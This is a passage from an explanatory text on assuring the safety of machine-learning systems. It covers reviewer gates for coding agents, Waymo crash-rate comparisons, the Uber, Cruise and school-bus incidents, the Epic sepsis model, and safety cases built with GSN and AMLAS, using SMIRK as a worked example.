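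Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to stop the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a book on AI systems that write software, distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. After an advisory review, a change can still go ahead even if the record shows that it was rejected. An effective gate connects the decision to the mechanism that carries out the change, so that a rejection blocks it. Developers can test a gate by having a reviewer reject an output during a trial run and checking that the system stops. The test should also include a reviewer who does not answer, because if the system proceeds after a time limit, reviewers who are too overloaded to respond in time cannot stop it.

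## What deployed systems have shown

Records from deployed systems provide a count of actual harm and can reveal hazards that nobody had listed. Much of the public evidence comes from driverless taxis, because US companies must report the taxis' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its safety data page. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts and intervals below are calculated from Waymo's published figures, on the assumption that the human rate is exact.

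| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The human crash rates come from police crash records and state mileage data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to an earlier 56.7 million miles, matching the human data to Waymo's driving by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. Dividing the number of crashes by the mileage of all vehicles would make human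 drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Police records miss many crashes, so Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The estimate is national and may not fit these cities, and the intervals in the table do not include that uncertainty. Waymo does not correct the other two outcomes for underreporting.

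Some of the reduction in injuries occurs because driverless cars often travel empty, which puts fewer people at risk. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as crashes that caused an injury, so empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction.

The human average that Waymo compares itself with also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says this is the right comparison for judging its effect on present road safety, and that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that used newer human-driven cars as a stricter benchmark. In that study, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those cars and 92% fewer than all human-driven vehicles.

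### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, checked the comparison by a different method. They read the description of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side.

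They judged that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes met or might have met this standard. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with known injuries, Waymo's rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. Waymo had 372 driverless crashes in their sample, and counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, almost double the human rate. But the researchers dismissed 308 of these, and about 139 of those dismissals would have to be wrong for Waymo's rate to match that of human drivers. Many of the dismissed crashes were very minor, and the researchers counted every uncertain case against Waymo.

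The advantage varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on very few crashes. The advantage also varied by type of crash. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often, but the uncertainty interval for that figure includes zero.

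These results don't extend to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for every company that files reports, which doesn't require mileage. This comparison can show that a company has an unusual share of one crash type, but not whether its cars crash often.

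### What a fleet's crash rate leaves out

Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's true rate were half that, chance could easily hide the difference. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven enough miles.

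The published rate also pools all the software versions Waymo has used. A bad release that doubled the injury crash rate for 10 million miles would add about seven crashes to the 183, well within random variation. Waymo acknowledges that splitting the data by version would leave too little for statistical comparisons, and it relies on evaluating each version before release.

The crash rate also does not show how well any one component works, because it reflects the whole system. A detector could get worse while better planning kept the rate steady. Investigations of single events are more useful for judging a component because they trace what each part did, although they cannot show how often the same thing would happen.

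### Uber in Tempe: a delay before braking

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software kept reclassifying her. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software discarded her earlier positions with each new classification when predicting her path. It therefore kept losing the evidence that she was crossing.

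The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The system recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to stop. It then delayed braking for another second. Uber had added this delay because of false alarms, so that the system could confirm the hazard or the human operator could take over. Braking immediately would have reduced the speed of the impact.

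Because of the pause, the safety argument relied on the operator, who was not watching the road. Police concluded that she had been streaming a television programme. Uber also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, which removed a check that used separate software.

Uber ended its Arizona tests two months later, as METRO Magazine reported. According to the NTSB, Uber then removed the one-second pause, kept the Volvo braking system active, and made the software retain an object's history when its classification changes.

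### Cruise in San Francisco: a fallback that caused harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then classified the crash as a side impact, started to pull over and dragged her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

When a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, its fallback of pulling over relied on perception that had already failed. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, but the safe response with someone under the car is to stay still. The robotaxi could select the right response only if it detected where she was. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the robotaxi had failed to detect her location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and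 made an error about its own position (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*).

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because, according to its filing as quoted by NHTSA, they could try to pull over when they should have stayed still, including after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. The new software kept the car still in such cases, which reduces this hazard but may leave more cars stopped in traffic.

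The aftermath also showed that incomplete field evidence can mislead. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the state's motor vehicle department said the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. An investigator who knew only that the car had stopped after the collision would have judged the fallback a success. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

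### Waymo in a power cut: a queue for remote help

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across the city. Waymo cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

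Waymo introduced the confirmation step as a precaution in its early operations, when the fleet was smaller, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. In a large power cut, it became a common cause of delay across the fleet, which is the overload that the staffing calculation predicts. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that stalled robotaxis also blocked one another. Staff who handle each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

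Waymo paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park. It then began sending them data about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively, and said it would revise its emergency procedures. Referring fewer cases to people shortens the queues but also reduces human checking. To show that the change is safe, Waymo would need evidence that the cars usually decide correctly in the cases they no longer refer.

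### School buses: a wrong answer from the remote check

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, after a media report that a Waymo car had passed one in Atlanta in September 2025. Waymo issued a recall that December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 violations since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

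In a later case, escalation itself failed. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked remote assistance whether it was a school bus with active signals. NTSB investigators found that an agent in Michigan answered "No" and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt. The agent's answer overrode the car's correct decision to stop. A safer rule might keep the car stationary while its sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent replies.

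In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the new software was fully in place. The fix therefore did not eliminate the hazard. It may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was longer and Waymo's fleet was growing. A fair test would compare the share of encounters with stopped buses in which a car failed to wait, before and after the update.

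The case also raises the question of when a company should stop operating. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads during school bus hours and that Waymo refused. Keeping the cars off the roads at those times would have protected children while engineers worked on a fix, without relying on the cars to recognise school buses.

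### Closed freeway lanes: a smaller operating domain

Waymo did accept such a restriction for freeways. In November 2026 it issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault that a software update had already fixed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder, trying to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

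California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. As of late November, it had no permanent fix. A related hazard had already led to a recall in June, after cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

Removing freeways from the operational design domain is an effective fallback because the car can enforce this restriction with a map and does not have to recognise cones or signs, which it had been failing to do.

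According to Waymo, none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they could not have affected its crash rate. The comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways. A fleet can crash far less often than human drivers and still repeat a dangerous error, and a crash rate averaged over city streets does not measure the risk to workers in a closed lane.

### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

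Hospitals can sometimes measure how well a single learned component performs in service, because their records contain both its scores and the patients' later diagnoses. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) did this for a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, supplied the model, and hundreds of US hospitals used it.

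The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, they found:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The alarm missed 67% of sepsis cases and went off for 17% of patients without sepsis. That is about seven false alarms for every correct one, enough to teach busy staff to ignore them. The 843 correct alerts also overstate the alarm's usefulness, because clinicians had already acted in most of those cases. Only 183 of the alerts concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

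Epic had reported accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers measured 0.63, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and ranking patients perfectly scores 1. Their result came from one medical centre, but it showed that hospitals could not rely on the developer's figures without checking them.

In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders may flag what a doctor already suspects instead of giving an earlier warning.

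The Michigan figures do not apply to versions of the model retrained for individual hospitals. Each hospital has to measure its own version's performance, preferably before clinicians see the alerts. Once clinicians act on the alerts, early treatment may prevent some cases of sepsis, and those correct warnings will then look like false alarms in the records.

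## Assembling the evidence into a safety case

Crash records, proofs and test results each support a narrow claim. A safety case has to combine these claims into an argument that the whole system is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, note that a safety case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents.

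### Goals, strategies and evidence

Readers can lose track of an argument of that length, so many authors draw it as a diagram. They often use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998, according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026). A GSN diagram has the main goal at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

The examples in the table come from SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians that Swedish researchers and companies built in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) contains the complete safety case for SMIRK's ML component.

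| Element | Meaning | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that the authors have to support | The component meets its safety requirements |
| Strategy | The reasoning that splits a goal into smaller ones | Consider development and deployment separately |
| Solution | Evidence for a goal | Results on images of people who were not in the training data |
| Context | The conditions in which a goal applies | Rural roads in clear daylight |
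| Assumption | A statement that the argument relies on without supporting it | The hazard analysis gave the component the right requirements |

GSN marks a goal that still lacks support with a hollow diamond, which makes unfinished parts easy to find. A diagram without diamonds can still contain weak evidence or bad reasoning.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the safety argument while developing the component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages. Each stage has a template argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) that developers complete with their own requirements, data and results.

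| Stage | What the developers have to show | What the SMIRK team produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements the component has to meet, and in which conditions | Two hazards, an operational design domain (ODD) and a system description |
| 2. Requirements | The ML requirements express those needs in a form that suits a model | Twelve requirements and a formal inspection |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | About 185 GB of simulated images and records, in three separate sets |
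| 4. Learning | The model and its training suit the requirements | A development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets the requirements on data that did not influence its training | Tests led by engineers who had not developed the model |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets the requirements inside the complete system | Simulated drives and a log of known errors |

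The second stage turns requirements written in ordinary language into measurable ones. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a requirement that a car 50 metres from a crossing identify pedestrians "in their correct position". For the model, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around each pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

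Developers may have to go through the stages several times. If verification shows that the model fails in some condition, they may need a new requirement for that condition, then more data and more training.

AMLAS covers only the ML component. The acceptable level of risk comes from the safety analysis of the whole system, and the AMLAS argument depends on the assumption that this analysis gave the component the right requirements. The safety case for the vehicle has to support that assumption. This matters because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, complex systems often fail when their designers have drawn the system boundary too narrowly.

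### SMIRK's hazards, requirements and data

When SMIRK's radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a small version of the YOLOv5 network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor compares that part of the image with the training data, and simple rules exclude impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK then brakes as hard as it can. The ODD is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian.

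The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake when no pedestrian is there, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

The requirements set numerical limits for both hazards. The team took one limit, 93% correct detections, from an example in the AMLAS guidance and based others on earlier research. They checked that SMIRK could meet the 93%, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of accidents. The requirements therefore do not show how often a car that met them all would hit someone.

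All the images came from the simulator, which had eight human figures. Each figure walked or ran through the same 616 scenarios. The team used three figures for training, two for internal tests and three for the final verification. They also placed simple shapes in the car's path, with cylinders in the training data and spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids in the tests. Keeping the figures separate made the verification fairer, but three figures are very few to train on.

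### One claim from the top goal to its evidence

The argument about missed pedestrians runs as follows:

1. The top goal is that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, within the ODD.
2. The authors divide this into a claim about development and a claim about deployment.
3. The development claim is that the trained model meets the requirements. The authors split it by hazard, into missed pedestrians and ghost braking.
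4. For missed pedestrians, the claim is that the component identifies them in all valid scenarios when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. Numerical limits define adequate performance, and further requirements say that pose, size and appearance must not matter.
5. The model meets these requirements on the verification data. Three supporting claims are that the testers were independent of the developers, that the data were sufficient and that the test platform resembled the one in use.
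6. The evidence is a set of results on 208,884 images.

The claim about the test platform is easy to support, because SMIRK is meant to run only in the simulator. Borg and colleagues say that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Supporting the claim for a real car would require recordings from real roads and probably much more work.

### Where the results fall short

The table shows the main results on the verification data.

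| Requirement | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m: at least 93% of images | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m: at most 7% of images | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m: at most 0.1% of images | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses: at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the monitor, the network exceeded the limit on false detections. The monitor reduced these from 330 to 23 and rejected every cube and pyramid. Most of the remaining 23 were distant children whose bounding boxes fit poorly. Braking for them would have been right, so these detections don't count as ghost braking.

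But the monitor also rejected real pedestrians, so misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927 images. The miss rate is still below the 7% limit, so the requirement counts as met in the safety case.

SMIRK fails the requirement on sequences as the team wrote it. The component was allowed to miss a pedestrian in more than one image in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but it did so in 2.3%. Borg and colleagues instead compare the result with a limit of 3%, without explaining the difference, and conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

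The averages also don't show that 2,546 (92%) of the 2,762 misses that the monitor added involved a road worker, the only man in the verification data. All of the added misses occurred within 50 metres. If the three people in the data appeared within that distance equally often, as their identical scenarios suggest, SMIRK missed the road worker in 8% to 9% of the images of him at that range, above the 7% limit.

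The network itself had recognised the road worker well. The monitor probably rejected him because the training data contained nobody dressed like him. Borg and colleagues examined the results for children separately, because the network had the most difficulty with them, and found that those results met the limits. They did not make the same check for the road worker. One of their requirements is that appearance must not affect recognition, but it sets no numerical limit.

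In operation, the effect could be larger than the image counts suggest, because once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as unfamiliar even if later images look normal. SMIRK braked for the road worker in all four planned drives that included him, but four successes are too few to rule out a problem of this size.

The system tests had 25 planned scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 m/s. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed had fallen only from 16 to 15.99 m/s when it hit her. Moderate braking of 5 m/s² would have cut the speed by about 5 m/s in the roughly one second before impact, so the short distance does not seem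 to fully explain the result. Both tests count as passes because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid the collision.

The team switched off the monitor for objects less than 10 metres away, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people, so it does not check objects that first appear at close range. When the monitor wrongly rejects a pedestrian, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver, so the safety argument relies on the driver paying attention.

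### ACAS Xu: an argument with a full specification

In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) wrote an assurance argument for a component that was easier to argue for, the hybrid version of ACAS Xu, in which stored entries from the original advice table correct the networks. They based the argument on the draft aviation standard for learned components and warn that it is their own interpretation of that draft.

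The central step depends on treating the original table as the full specification. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, if the hybrid gives the same advice as the table everywhere, its developers have checked every requirement. In the earlier study of this design, the best networks agreed with the table only 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. These disagreements did not weaken the argument, because the hybrid used the stored entries wherever a network might disagree with the table.

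SMIRK's developers cannot do the same. They know which test images the network got wrong, but nobody has a table of the correct answers for all the images a camera could capture. The network's error rate of a few per cent is an estimate from three simulated people, and its errors on other people are unknown.

Engineers still have to use simulated encounters and flight tests to show that the table's advice is good. They also have to show that the sensors supply the right positions for the other aircraft.

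### Combining evidence under one hazard

Most components need several kinds of evidence. Christensen and colleagues cite a review of certification methods for machine learning which found that no single method was sufficient at every level of criticality. For the landing camera, the hazard of a wrong position had a target of 5 in 1,000,000 approaches. An argument for it could combine evidence like this:

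| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The network reports a wrong position on at most 1 approach in 2,000 | Recorded approaches at airports absent from the training data | Conditions that nobody recorded |
| The monitor misses at most 1% of these errors | Tests on the network's own errors | Errors of a new kind |
| The monitor calculates correctly | Proof | Wrong runway dimensions in the database |
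| The system withdraws the guidance in time | Fault injection with timing measurements | Delays that the tests did not produce |

Each item of evidence supports a different part of the argument, so a strong item cannot make up for a weak one. A proof that the monitor calculates correctly would not help if the monitor missed 10% of wrong positions that happen to fit the runway's shape.

Several items can also support the same claim, but they add much less if they share an assumption. Suppose engineers consider it equally likely, before testing, that a camera is adequate or inadequate. They test it in a simulator that passes every adequate camera. If the simulator is realistic, it passes only 10% of inadequate cameras. There is a 10% chance that the simulator is unrealistic, and in that case every camera passes. The probability that an inadequate camera passes is then

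$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$$

For two tests with different scenarios in the same simulator, it is $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 = 0.109$.

| Tests passed | Chance that an inadequate camera passes | Probability that the camera is adequate |
|---|---|---|
| One in the simulator | 19% | 84% |
| Two in the same simulator | 10.9% | 90% |
| Any number in the same simulator | At least 10% | At most 91% |
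| One in the simulator and one equally good flight test | 3.6% | 97% |

Treating the two simulator tests as independent would give 97%, the figure that the flight test actually achieves. An unrealistic simulator does not affect the flight test, though the flight test can fail for other reasons.

SMIRK's image tests and simulated drives used the same simulator and the same human figures. All the simple shapes also had the same radar signature, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. Agreement between the two sets of tests is therefore weak evidence about real roads.

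### Recording doubts

A safety case can include defeaters, which are recorded reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. Yu and colleagues describe an extension of GSN with two types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. The figure of 2.3%, for example, counts against the claim that SMIRK meets its requirement on sequences. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. For example, the shared radar signature weakens the evidence that SMIRK rejects all kinds of object, without showing that it fails to.

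Defeaters, or doubts about the argument, are central to Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. The team writing the safety case investigates each doubt, then shows that it is mistaken, changes the system or the argument, or accepts it as a residual doubt and explains why the remaining risk is small enough. The team keeps resolved doubts on record so that later reviewers can see what it considered. It should finish only when it believes that no credible new information would change the decision. The reliability of that judgment depends on how thoroughly the team searched for doubts.

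Assurance 2.0 also evaluates evidence by how well it separates a true claim from a false one. In the simulator example, an adequate camera is about 5.3 times as likely as an inadequate one to pass the first test. Among cameras that pass the first test, an adequate one is only 1.7 times as likely as an inadequate one to pass the second. This calculation shows that the second test adds little evidence beyond the first.

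### Putting numbers on confidence

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes how to separate a safety argument from the argument for having confidence in it. The confidence argument covers whether the stated context is valid, whether each item of evidence is sound, and whether each step of reasoning holds. It also identifies the remaining uncertainties and gives reasons why they are too small to matter.

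Other methods produce a number for the whole case. Bayesian methods assign probabilities to the claims and update them with the evidence. Methods based on Dempster–Shafer theory can leave some belief unassigned. For example, an assessor might put 70% on a claim being true and 10% on its being false, and leave 20% unassigned because the evidence is incomplete. "Baconian" methods count how many of the identified doubts have been eliminated, such as eight out of ten.

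Burton and Herd object that these methods need reliable confidence values as inputs, but these values are uncertain and subjective. The problem grows with the number of claims. If an argument needs 20 independent claims to be true and the assessor is 95% confident in each, the overall confidence is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. To reach 95% overall, the assessor would need about 99.7% confidence in each claim. With 99% confidence in each, the overall figure would be only 82%, and few people can judge whether they are 99% or 99.7% sure.

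In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen proposed methods for quantifying confidence. They found that each could give implausible results, such as high confidence despite missing or contrary evidence. This is a good reason not to let a single confidence score decide whether to release a system, though it does not count against measured quantities such as error rates. Burton and Herd conclude that a sound case needs both measurements and qualitative arguments.

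### Support for a conclusion already reached

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, treated the safety case as paperwork, and left many of the hazards they identified unresolved.

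Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. She also noted that little research had tested whether safety cases work.

Defenders of safety cases accept that this happens. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that only confirm a decision. To prevent this, they argue, developers should begin the case at the start of development, when they can still change the design in response to a newly found hazard, and maintain it until the system leaves service. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout development as well as the final tests. They think developers of general-purpose AI have so far concentrated too much on arguments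 written just before release.

The Nimrod Review proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", a name meant to direct attention to what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Defeaters address Leveson's objection more directly, because they make looking for problems part of the authors' job. However, authors who believe in their system may record only the doubts they can answer.

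The published safety case for SMIRK supports both sides. It concludes that every requirement was met when one was not, but it also presents that requirement alongside the results, so an outsider can find the discrepancy. This would have been harder with an unstructured collection of test reports and impossible with a confidential safety case.

### Does independent review work?

Kelly's review method has four steps. Reviewers work out what the argument is, check that it follows the rules of the notation, check that it contains enough information to judge, and then try to defeat it. Yu and colleagues explain that reviewers may never get to the last step because they can spend so much effort extracting the argument from hundreds of pages that they comment mainly on its presentation. Reviewers also usually know the system less well than its developers do, which safety case authors often forget.

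Evidence on independent review from actual cases is mixed. The SMIRK team held two formal inspections, in which each reviewer examined a document alone before the group met to compare findings. One inspection led to new requirements that a pedestrian's size and appearance must not affect recognition. Engineers from a separate company led the verification, but the team still used a limit of 3% where the requirement allowed 1%. The Nimrod Review criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, for failing to check the work properly.

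These examples show that review can find gaps and can miss serious errors, but not how often it misses them. Researchers could measure the miss rate by planting known flaws in safety cases and counting how many the reviewers miss, as testers do with monitors.

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review GSN cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote instructions from them, and asked four models to review cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 performed best and GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models found and described some real problems, but they also reported some that didn't exist and made comments too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

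Their scores measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, not the share of flaws that a reviewer finds. All four models are also far behind those available in December 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. A model might be especially useful for routine comparisons, such as checking every limit in the results against the wording of the requirement, which would have exposed SMIRK's 3%.

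### What must reopen the case

A safety case applies to a particular version of a system under stated conditions, so each context and assumption in the diagram needs monitoring after release.

| Change | What may no longer hold | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Test results, confidence threshold and the monitor's error rates | Verification on new data, including tests of the monitor |
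| New camera or other sensor | Suitability of the training images, monitor settings and timing | Data checks, probably retraining, and tests of the whole system |
| New operating area | Hazards, ODD and the frequency of difficult conditions | The whole case, starting with its scope |
| Accident or near miss | Completeness of the hazard list, or an estimated error rate | Hazard analysis and a search for other failures with the same cause |

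If the SMIRK team adds the road worker to the training data so that the monitor accepts him, they can no longer use him to test how SMIRK handles unfamiliar people. That leaves only two of the three verification figures, so they need new ones, preferably including several in unusual clothing. They also have to repeat the tests with simple shapes, because a monitor that accepts more kinds of people may accept more cones too.

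Extending SMIRK to towns would affect much more. Its ODD allows no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian, so the hazard analysis did not cover a person who is partly hidden by a parked car, sitting in a wheelchair or walking in a crowd. The existing results would still hold for empty rural roads, but they would support little of the new safety case.

For smaller changes, engineers need to know which claims depend on which evidence. The SMIRK team published a table that links each ML requirement to the data requirements that support it. If they changed the camera, they could use the table to trace the requirement on image format to the claim that SMIRK identifies pedestrians.

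An incident can reopen a safety case even if no component has changed. After the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the company could no longer argue that pulling over was a safe response to every minor collision. Gradual fleet growth can have the same effect, as it did for Waymo's remote checks at dark traffic lights. A case that relies on remote staff should therefore state the largest number of simultaneous requests they can handle, and its owners should review it before the fleet's requests could exceed that number.

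Some owners do not control when their model changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications rely on language models from other companies, which may update them without notice. The owner may then be using a version it has not tested. The paper proposes linking the claims in the safety case to continuing measurements, so that a change in performance becomes visible. These measurements may take time to reveal a rare failure, so for a safety-critical use the owner should also insist on a fixed version, or switch to the fallback after each update until the new version has passed the tests.
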